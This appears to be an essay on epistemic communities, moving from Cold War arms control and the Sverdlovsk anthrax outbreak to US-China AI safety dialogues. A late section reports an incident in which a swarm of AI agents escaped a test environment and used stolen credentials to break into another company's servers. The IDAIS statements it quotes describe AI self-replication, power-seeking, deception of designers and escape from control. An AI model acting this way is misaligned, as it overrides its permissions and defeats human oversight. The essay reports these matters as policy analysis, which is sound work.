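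The political scientist Karen Litfin tested the sociological view against the ozone treaty, Haas's best case. Hughes reports that she found scientists helped frame the problem, but many were reluctant to say what governments should do about it. Once they had published their results, anyone could use them. Litfin gave most of the credit to "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who interpreted the science for policymakers, and she thought their interpretation mattered more than the facts. Similarly, in the American debate of 1969, both supporters and opponents of Safeguard argued from the vulnerability of retaliatory forces.

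Haas could reply that he counted concerned policymakers as part of his ozone community, so some of Litfin's brokers may have belonged to it. That would narrow the disagreement, but it would also mean that the community's influence came partly from people who were good at choosing and presenting findings. This is closer to Litfin's view than to the idea that policymakers take their direction from science.

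Haas and his critics disagree more sharply about climate change. In 1985 scientists meeting at Villach in Austria moved from asking for more research towards asking for political action. The US Department of Energy objected that government officials had not been involved. The United States then proposed an assessment led by governments, and in 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member states elect its chair. Haas complained that its design was meant "to keep science on a tight leash", and thought scientists would have given more useful advice if governments had left them alone. His critics doubt that scientists can be separated from governments in this way. Hughes cites Peter Newell's finding that political pressure led the panel's scientists to censor themselves and be selective about what they included.

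In *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, Jasanoff also questions whether agreement among scientists leads to action. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 achieved little on climate change, which should have been an easy case if scientific agreement led to action, as many people had assumed.

Experts' politics and nationality also seem to affect their advice. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, describes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that their policy preferences varied with their country and their place on the left-right spectrum. In her own research on growth hormones for cattle, American and European experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side's interpretation helped justify its government's policy. These results suggest that shared training does not always produce shared advice, but they do not show that both groups were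 equally right about the hormones.

### Circular arguments

Haas's definition is not circular, because success is not one of its four tests, but scholars can make it circular when they apply it. Dunlop found 638 works that cite his 1992 introduction, but few of them identify a community by its shared beliefs. Most use the term for any group of experts who give advice. A scholar who begins with a treaty and works backwards will nearly always find some experts who wanted it. Calling these experts an epistemic community and crediting them with the treaty does not explain how it came about.

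It is also hard to say who belonged to Adler's community. Wohlstetter and Brennan were both arguing for missile defence by 1969. If they were still members, the community was split on the question where Adler thinks it had most influence. If they had left it by changing their minds, the community agreed only because the historian had removed the people who disagreed. Adler partly avoids the problem by describing several factions with some common ground, but the looser the group, the harder it is to say what it did as a group. Demortain (2017) concludes that "epistemic community" is mostly a label for loose sets of experts who circulate knowledge and successfully claim to own it.

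A theory that experts share can also seem to be confirmed because leaders act on it. In the game described earlier, a government holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If experts in both capitals persuade their leaders that the chance is 90 percent, neither country builds. If they persuade their leaders that it is 40 percent, both countries build, and the experts look right in either case.

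This is not necessarily a problem for Adler's argument. A belief about what the rival will do can become true because both sides hold it, much as a banknote has value because people expect others to accept it. Adler thought that experts had helped to create a shared belief of this kind. But the arms controllers also claimed that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely, and agreement could not make that claim true. The superpowers signed the ABM Treaty, so the claim was never tested.

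Thirty years then passed without a nuclear war. Suppose the arms controllers' theory implied a 95 percent chance of this under the treaty, and a rival theory, that large nuclear forces deter attack whatever defences exist, implied the same chance. The thirty years would then be no reason to prefer either theory. Cross writes that policymakers treated the arms controllers' untested theory as proven and so turned it into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

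The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 partly tested the arms controllers' argument. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced several new nuclear weapons and presented them as an answer to American missile defences, much as the arms controllers would have predicted. But Russian officials had been using the same argument for decades, so a leader who wanted new weapons for other reasons could have borrowed it as an excuse.

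### Communities that fail

Dunlop would avoid the circularity by judging experts' influence by what decision-makers learned, rather than by whether the experts got the policy they wanted. She argues that international agreements are extreme cases and that experts are usually no longer involved when officials make the final decision. By Dunlop's standard, the scientists had succeeded with McNamara even though he announced the Sentinel system.

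Dunlop had begun to work this out in an exchange with the political scientist David Toke in 1999 and 2000. Toke thought that scholars had exaggerated experts' access to decision-makers, and that governments may know more than experts about handling an uncertain crisis. They also disagreed about whether Haas had put experts above campaigners. Dunlop maintained that Haas distinguished experts by their knowledge and did not claim they were morally superior.

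But Dunlop herself complained that Haas never said which of his four tests mattered most. In the nuclear case, the answer determines whether the disarmers who accepted arms control for the time being belonged to the community. They were members if a common policy is enough, but only allies if shared values are essential, in which case the community was smaller than it looked.

Dunlop later distinguished expert communities that form by themselves from those that governments assemble, sometimes to justify a decision already made. For instance, European leaders who wanted a monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to create one. Such leaders learn from experts how to reach a goal but still choose the goal themselves. Eisenhower's science advisers don't fit clearly into either group, since several of them later campaigned against another president's missile defence.

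Cross suggests measuring a community's strength from the inside, by how its members are selected and trained, how often and how closely they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. A community can be strong on some of these and weak on others. This approach is a clear improvement because researchers can measure all four before anyone knows what a government will decide, and so can test her hypothesis that cohesive communities have more influence.

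Cross's best example is the European Union's military committee, on which three-star generals and admirals represent their countries. When a government sends firm instructions that conflict with the committee's consensus, its representative will often stay away and let a deputy read them out. This is good evidence that the members form views as a group, independently of their governments, and none of them is there as a scientist. Cross thinks diplomats, judges and even clergy can also form epistemic communities, and cites Nukhet Sandal's work on Protestant leaders who helped end apartheid in South Africa.

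The loosely knit American arms controllers are a difficult case for Cross, because they influenced policy more than many tighter groups have. Her wider definition also weakens Haas's distinction between experts and campaigners, since it is hard to imagine anomalous data making a bishop withdraw his advice on apartheid. She also concedes most of the sociologists' argument when she says that what matters is whether society recognises a group's knowledge, whether or not anyone has proved it.

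Studies of expert communities that failed to change policy may help more. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) examines specialists in health technology assessment, the practice of judging whether a treatment works well enough to justify public funding. Communities promoting this method formed in Poland around 2002 and in the Czech Republic around 2011. The Polish specialists trained officials, gained influence in the health ministry and persuaded the minister that the method would solve two urgent problems, how to comply with a European directive and how to decide which services the state should cover. The Czech specialists also campaigned for the method, but their country did not adopt it as an institution.

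Both groups could count as epistemic communities by Haas's tests, so the Czech case avoids the circular reasoning. Löblová's possible reasons for such failures include poor access, stronger rivals and weak cohesion, but she also stresses that decision-makers may not want the advice. This explanation could also become circular if the only evidence that a minister wanted advice is that he took it. Poland offers better evidence that the ministry wanted advice, because the directive would have caused it trouble even if no experts had come forward.

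All of these proposals concern influence and do not help an outsider tell whether the experts are right. Jeremy Youde found two opposed communities in South African AIDS policy, and the one he called "counter-epistemic" rejected the accepted account of the disease. Its members had their own causal theory and a policy based on it. President Thabo Mbeki took them seriously, and his government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

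### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, after urging from scientists including Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard. The Soviet Union signed the convention but, as Infection Control Today recounts, secretly maintained and expanded its programme for decades.

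Soviet scientists had some part in that decision. According to Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the programme who left for the United States in 1992, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Evangelista and others saw access to Soviet leaders as the key to moderate policies in the 1980s, but scientists could also use that access to start an arms race.

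In April and May 1979, anthrax killed between 64 and nearly 70 people, depending on the count, in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies thought the victims had breathed in spores from a military laboratory in the city. According to the newspaper Dawn, the Soviet military did not inform the civilian authorities and left local health officials to work out what to do.

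For a time Meselson and some other Western specialists found the official Soviet explanation plausible. Soviet physicians presented it in detail in the United States in 1988. Anthrax lives in soil and infects grazing animals, people can catch it from meat, and livestock near Sverdlovsk really had died. New cases had also appeared for about six weeks, whereas many experts expected the victims of a single release to fall ill within days. Meselson also had reason to be wary of American accusations. In the early 1980s the US government had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying poisonous "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and he and his colleagues had shown that samples of it were bee droppings.

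Meselson had asked for years to visit Sverdlovsk, and got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in the region in 1979, had just said publicly that the military was to blame. The team still had to establish what had happened, since a politician's statement can be wrong or convenient. They interviewed local doctors, visited cemeteries, examined autopsy specimens, and called on bereaved families to ask where each victim had lived and worked. They had not known how people would react, but Meselson recalled to Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, that "everybody gave them tea and cake".

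*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, animals had died along the same line. The zone ran parallel to a northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak, and the paper concluded that the laboratory was the source. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and there is no reason for those places to lie in a line downwind of a laboratory. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept material from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that this was "definitive proof".

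The map of victims could not show what went wrong inside the laboratory. UTMB, a medical school in Texas, says a maintenance worker removed an air filter and nobody replaced it before production resumed on 2 April 1979, but Infection Control Today describes the filter as faulty.

American intelligence agencies had therefore been right about the source while respected independent scientists doubted them. The scientists were not careless, but they lacked the evidence they needed. They and the Soviet physicians belonged to the same profession and broadly agreed on what would settle the question, but the KGB had confiscated the hospital records and foreigners could not visit the city. The professional ties that Cross regards as a strength may have made the false account easier to believe. Some of the physicians may also have believed it themselves, in which case correctly judging them to be sincere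 would not have revealed that the account was false.

The sociologists of knowledge can find support in this, because for thirteen years the Soviet state largely controlled what evidence experts could use. But the state could not change which way the wind had blown, and Russian and American scientists reached the same conclusion once they could compare the victims' addresses with the weather records. Meselson gave up his earlier view when the evidence contradicted it, as Haas expected members of an epistemic community to do. By then the Soviet programme had continued for about twenty years despite a treaty banning it.

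## How far experts under a one-party state or an AI company can speak for themselves

In 1988 Soviet physicians told American audiences that bad meat had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. The audiences could judge the medical argument but could not tell whether the physicians were free to make a different one. The rival accounts of Cold War arms control differ on how much that freedom matters. Adler's account requires Soviet experts who could be persuaded by an argument and then say so at home. Risse's and Evangelista's accounts mainly require experts whom leaders listen to, so a scientist who repeats instructions abroad may still influence policy by reporting frankly on his return. Scholars who put interests first expect governments to send experts who will say what suits the government. China is a useful test because the Communist Party controlled its scientists closely and historians have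 seen some of the files.

### Chinese scientists at Pugwash

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each wrote to Li Siguang, a prominent Chinese geologist, about the manifesto on nuclear war that Russell had drawn up with Albert Einstein. According to Wu's (2023) review of Gordon Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, Foreign Ministry officials held numerous meetings about the letters, and the matter reached the office of Premier Zhou Enlai. The officials drafted replies in Li's name, but Russell never got an answer. Li, who was ill for part of that year, does not appear in any of the discussions.

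The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which invited scientists as individuals. Barrett's article *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018) draws on Chinese archives for 1957 to 1964. He found that high-ranking party officials helped choose the Chinese participants, shape their message and set their aims. The officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreign scientists and show solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they may also have hoped to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. Barrett concluded that political suitability mattered far more than scientific knowledge in the choice of participants.

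The theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan, who had a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, represented China at the Pugwash conferences from 1957 to 1959. He met Zhou Enlai for a briefing before the first conference. There he talked freely to foreigners without minders or translators, but an account of each conversation went into a confidential report to the Foreign Ministry. *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), a chapter of Barrett's book, argues that officials expected scientists to act as agents of the state, but that scientists abroad had some say in how they handled and reported conversations. Historians can document the instructions Zhou Peiyuan received much better than his opinions. Wu notes that the motives of the Chinese scientists in the book remain "largely enigmas".

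Barrett also thinks Beijing used Pugwash to hide its plans for a bomb. His article treats China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, as a main reason for China's withdrawal from Pugwash, while his book dates the end of its engagement under Mao to the Moscow conference of 1960.

The historian John Krige, reviewing the article in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, objected that Barrett had no evidence that other participants were fooled. He also thought Western delegates were less independent than they looked. Jerome Wiesner, for instance, needed no instructions, because he could be counted on to present views already under discussion in Washington. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. At other times American delegates stayed close to the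 White House because doing so gave them more standing with their foreign counterparts.

The comparison is limited, because American scientists campaigned against Safeguard while the president was trying to get it through the Senate, and no Chinese delegate in Mao's time could have done anything similar. But Krige is right that experts can follow their government's line without orders. In 1959 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky led the American side at technical talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests in space. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, quotes his later judgement that the attempt to separate science from politics there was "essentially a failure". Whenever the two delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists thought verification would be easier than the Americans did, which matched what each government wanted.

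A delegate who speaks under instructions can still reveal something about his government, even if he reveals nothing about his own beliefs. Suppose, in an invented example, that an American sees a 50 percent chance that a visiting scientist really believes missile defences are dangerous. An independent scientist might say so 80 percent of the time if she believes it and 20 percent if she does not, so hearing her say it raises the American's estimate to 80 percent. A delegate with orders to say it will do so whatever he believes, so the estimate stays at 50 percent. Now suppose the American wants to know whether the visitor's government is interested in a treaty, and again starts at 50 percent. If the delegate would raise the subject 70 percent of the time when his government is interested and 10 percent when it is not, hearing him raise it increases the estimate to 87.5 percent. The independent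 scientist's remark would not help here, because she would say the same thing whether or not her government was interested.

### Weapons scientists at the table

Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme, first wrote about arms control in 1963, in a report to Zhou Enlai titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that the superpowers had already done nearly all the tests they needed, could do the rest underground, and mainly wanted to stop China from getting a bomb. Twenty-five years later he supervised China's first regular talks on arms control with American scientists.

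The American side was a National Academy of Sciences committee, set up in 1980, that had held private talks with Soviet scientists. Panofsky, its chairman, was also advising the Chinese government on a particle accelerator in Beijing, and he used the goodwill this earned him to propose similar talks there. On 23 May 1988 he met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts, with only an undergraduate beside him to take notes. The Chinese group included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb.

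The first thing the Chinese asked about the committee was where its money came from. Panofsky said it came from private foundations and the Academy's general funds. According to Panofsky's diary, one speaker pointed out that if the Chinese took government money they would not be speaking as independent scientists, "and you wouldn't want that, would you?" Panofsky replied that his committee had faced the same imbalance with the Soviet Union, and that informal talks were still worth having if the participants could brief their governments. At the meeting he criticised American nuclear doctrine for driving up the number of weapons, but none of the Chinese directly questioned Chinese policy.

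A smaller group held the first formal meeting that October. Zhu had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. He stayed away from the sessions, but the Chinese participants reported to him every night, and he suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who took part, described this arrangement in 2012, after Zhu's death. Panofsky tried to brief Zhu at the closing banquet and found him uninterested in the details, which Zhu must already have known. The American committee met State Department officials before the trip and kept the embassy informed, but there is no sign that anyone in Washington directed its questions from day to day.

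Zhu's supervision made his colleagues less free to speak but probably made the talks more useful, because he advised the leadership and heard the American arguments within hours. In private conversations, Panofsky's group learned that China had softened its conditions for joining arms-control negotiations. Until then, China had required the superpowers to make deep cuts and to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. If the speakers had Zhu's approval, their remarks were better evidence of a change in Beijing than an independent professor's opinion would have been. In 1991 the Chinese side became a standing group, chaired by Zhu and made up entirely of government employees.

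### Learning or adapting

In 1996 the political scientist Iain Johnston asked whether China had learned from its contact with arms control or merely adapted to it. A government learns when it changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, and adapts when it changes only its tactics to suit new circumstances. Johnston thought adaptation explained most of what China had done by then.

Zhu's career offers evidence of both. He and his colleagues followed international arms control closely enough to foresee an American push for a ban on all nuclear tests, and they persuaded their government to speed up its own tests in 1986 and again in 1992. On 29 July 1996, hours after the last explosion in the series, China announced that it would stop testing. This was adaptation, because the experts used their knowledge of arms control to finish weapons before the limits arrived.

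At a meeting with Panofsky's committee in Irvine, California, in 1991, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. In a paper the next year, he and a co-author wrote that a new kind of weapon usually leads to a new round of the arms race, and that countermeasures may make the weapon pointless. This is very close to what American scientists had said about missile defence in the 1960s. Both views also suited China. Panofsky himself had told the Chinese in 1988 that the ABM Treaty protected their small nuclear force, and Zhu's remark at Irvine fitted his government's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. He may have believed both things, but neither conflicted with official policy.

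China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 is harder to explain. It had carried out 46 tests, on the latest count, while the United States had carried out 1,054. Johnston argued in *Social States* (2008) that material interest does not explain the decision well, since the treaty held China back more than its rivals, and that Chinese leaders cared about how other states would see them if they refused. Concern for reputation is neither learning nor quite what most people mean by adaptation. Hui Zhang, a physicist who has written a history of the Chinese programme, credits its last tests with breakthroughs towards lighter and smaller warheads. If he is right, the decision is less puzzling.

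An expert's influence is hard to trace, as a narrower dispute shows. China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as engineering. Panofsky argued against this, citing American and Soviet failures, and thought the talks had probably helped persuade Beijing to give up that right. The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had resisted him, also changed his mind, but insisted it was because he had realised how much pollution the explosions would cause. Wang concludes that, without fuller access to Chinese archives, nobody can tell whether the talks influenced Beijing's decision.

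### The laboratories and the Cox Report

American and Chinese weapons laboratories had meanwhile made direct contact. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first American atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes advice he received in May 1994 from Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist who had been linking Los Alamos with Chinese weapons scientists since 1978. Yang told him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". As a scientist, Hecker could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, but as an official he would have to go through the defence commission in Beijing.

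In practice, scientific exchange and intelligence gathering mixed a good deal. Yang had arranged for five Americans to visit the Lop Nur test site in 1990, and three of them were associated with intelligence analysis. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. The Chinese also kept secrets from their guests. In October 1994, while Hu Side was hosting Hecker at the academy's headquarters in Mianyang, the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge.

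Hecker was surprised by how much Hu could decide for himself. As head of the academy, Hu could approve foreign visits and joint work on his own signature, as long as no foreign officials took part. Hecker had less freedom. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) traces the exchanges to a letter of request from the State Department in July 1994, though Hecker says it only formalised more than a decade of contacts. The State Department then confined the work to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and a group drawn from six parts of the government oversaw it. As a result, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists. From what Hecker could see, the American government supervised its scientists more closely than the Chinese government did.

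The programme still produced a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials and managers equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials.

By then a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage was developing. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. A committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox, formed in 1998 to investigate satellite companies, took up the case and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. On 6 March 1999 *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they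 persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker thinks Lee's security violations were egregious but says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at the laboratory.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information on American warheads by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work, though China more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before giving them up. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the exchanges, rejects the committee's suggestion that they were uncontrolled and maintains that they had elaborate controls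 from the beginning. Hecker and the programme's other defenders had their own reputations at stake. But the informant appeared a year before the programme's first workshops, so his documents cannot have come from them, although Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s.

The exchanges stopped anyway. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume them, but General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons research, first required a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials in the George W. Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Qian would not give way, because the Cox Report had humiliated the Chinese scientists as well. Many people in China believed the report, and even the family and friends of the weapons programme's pioneers seemed to think the pioneers had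 stolen their designs. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang was still calling for the exchanges to resume.

The talks that Panofsky had started survived. The Chinese academy cut its ties with the American laboratories after the Cox Report but kept meeting university scholars and the National Academy's committee. The laboratories had offered more, including equipment and working knowledge of weapons, which also let Congress accuse them of giving something away. The committee was harder to accuse because it ran on foundation money and only held talks.

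### AI scientists and their employers

The Chinese scientists who attend IDAIS, the unofficial dialogues on AI safety, mostly work for state institutions. Andrew Yao, the most eminent of them, leads an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Xi Jinping wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work. In 2019 the science ministry appointed two other participants to its new expert committee on AI governance: Xue Lan as chairman and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a member. Another participant, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister.

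Such people have the access that Risse and Evangelista thought decisive in a centralised state. But they can't openly campaign against their government's policy as Panofsky's colleagues did, and the state restricts their contact with foreigners in their field. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials on their return whom they had met, much as Zhou Peiyuan had to during the Cold War.

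None of this proves that officials tell Chinese AI scientists what to say about the dangers of AI. The scientists' published research predates some of the dialogues, and a scientist can sincerely hold a view that is also official policy. But it took twenty-four years for Zhu's nightly instructions to become public, so the lack of a similar account today is only weak evidence that nothing similar happens.

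American participants' freedom to speak varies more sharply by employer. University professors can say what they like, but they usually have not seen the strongest models before release. Researchers at AI companies have seen them but have signed confidentiality agreements. Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the condition after the terms became public.

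In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides gave conflicting reasons, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain further.

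Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident that became public in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

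Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI regards the relevant evidence as sensitive. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and dismissed employees have reason to describe their own conduct favourably. On either account, though, the employer decides how much its researchers may tell outsiders, even an evaluator it invited. A Chinese scientist who hears an OpenAI employee describe the company's safeguards must allow for what that employee could lose by speaking more frankly.

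There are still large differences between a company and a one-party state. The three researchers published their letter and their account of events, and METR had released a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August. An American researcher who leaves one company can often join another or a university, a choice the Soviet physicians who knew about Sverdlovsk did not have. But while leaving makes a researcher more credible, it also ends their access to the company's unreleased models, so their knowledge goes out of date.

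The trade-off between influence and independence can be called an "autonomy dilemma", a term from the title of Kraft's *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000). Zhu's group had influence in Beijing because it answered to the military, but for the same reason Americans could not assume that its members were giving their own opinions. The history of the talks suggests that the theory of epistemic communities can hold without fully independent experts on both sides, as long as someone in each country has the leaders' attention and the other side has some way to check what it hears.

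How much an expert's independence matters therefore depends on the claim. Soviet scientists could check Garwin's calculations about lasers without trusting him, and the wind direction over Sverdlovsk did not depend on who reported it. Likewise, a researcher in Beijing can repeat an American experiment on an AI model that anyone can download, whoever paid for the original work. But if the claim is about how an unreleased model behaved inside an American company, or what a Chinese laboratory decided not to build, the listener must rely mostly on the speaker's word and needs to know who could punish the speaker for telling the truth.

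## Whether American and Chinese AI safety researchers share one understanding

Even if all researchers were free to speak, they might still disagree about what they fear and what governments should do about it. The most visible sign of agreement between Chinese and Western researchers is the series of statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Yao and Bengio have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

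In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* that organised communities of experts could help bring about limits on military AI, as Adler thought they had for missile defence. On this view, people who want limits can build such a community instead of waiting for one to form by itself. Maas was writing mainly about weapons, but IDAIS is close to what he had in mind. Its founders, however, reversed the order of events in Adler's account by bringing Chinese and Western scientists together before either group had won over its own government.

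### Five statements in three years

Nineteen people signed the first statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They saw a serious risk that future AI systems "may escape human control altogether". They asked governments to register powerful models, require outside audits, and define red lines. The developer of any system that crossed a red line would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

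In Beijing in March 2024, the participants set out the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It also says that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things. The signatories wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War. They assumed a stronger version of the claim that Adler's critics dispute.

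Six months later, in Venice, they called AI safety a global public good and asked states to keep it separate from their wider rivalry. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for safety cases, in which a developer would have to use quantitative analysis to convince scientists that a system's design was safe. The signatories also wanted research on verification, so that states could check developers' claims and perhaps, in time, each other's.

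In their July 2025 statement from Shanghai, the signatories began to write about loss of control in the present tense, saying that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, pointed out the change in its *Special Edition* (2025). Its chief executive, Brian Tse, was one of the signatories.

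The London dialogue of April 2026 focused mainly on cyberattacks. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists warned that people with very little technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They were almost as worried about biological weapons. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write these levels into a legal compact. The full text, printed in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), mentions loss of control once, near the end, among the broader risks ahead.

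Over three years, loss of control was described first as a future danger, then as a present one, and then mentioned only in closing. The last change may have come about because, by the spring of 2026, AI systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. It may also have been political, since terrorists with hacking tools threaten both governments, and either government can say so without admitting anything about its own laboratories. Scholars who give most weight to interests would expect experts to move towards topics on which their governments already agree.

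### Who signed, and who did not

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. The statements had 19, 24, 31 and 32 signatories respectively, and 58 different people signed at least one. Only six signed all four: Yao, Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, who run organisations that helped stage the dialogues.

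The Western side is less American than it may look. Its two most famous members, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, work in Canada. Only three of the twenty-four people who signed in Beijing held posts at American universities, and none of the five dialogues took place in the United States.

A few people from AI companies signed. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, a co-founder of Stepfun signed in Shanghai, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba is on any of the four lists. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body that helps write technical standards, signed in Shanghai. No signatory is listed as holding a post in the US government.

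### Shared values

The first of Haas's four tests is whether members share values. The IDAIS signatories think that an AI catastrophe would be unacceptable whichever country caused it, and that people must be able to stop an AI system. Hardly anyone would disagree, so these views do little to distinguish them. Their view that safety should stay outside the rivalry between states is more distinctive, and many officials in Washington and Beijing would reject it.

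American and Chinese researchers may also mean different things by human control. In a speech at the World AI Conference in 2026, Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time in public. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a broad definition of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. A safety researcher in Berkeley usually means only that people can correct a system or switch it off.

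Neither meaning specifies who should have control. A system that always obeyed the Chinese government would be under human control in the researcher's sense, and so would one that always obeyed the Pentagon, but each would alarm the other country. The American arms controllers did not face this problem in the same form, because they could want both sides' missiles to survive an attack without caring much who commanded them. The IDAIS signatories pass Haas's test of shared values, but mainly because they have left open who should control AI systems.

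### Shared causal beliefs

The signatories' case depends on two causal claims. The technical claim is that because developers train an AI system to get results instead of programming every step, it may learn to get them in ways nobody intended, and a capable enough system might hide this or resist correction. The strategic claim, which is closer to the arms controllers' theory, is that companies and countries that fear falling behind will test their systems less carefully. In 2023 the signatories asked governments to "rein in reckless competition".

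The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads and more than a hundred experts wrote, is the broadest statement of the technical claim. Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang are among its advisers. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) reported that China backed the 2026 edition and the United States refused to. That refusal reflects the American government's position and is little evidence of what American researchers think, since many of them contributed. The safety report explains how people might lose control of AI systems, but acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

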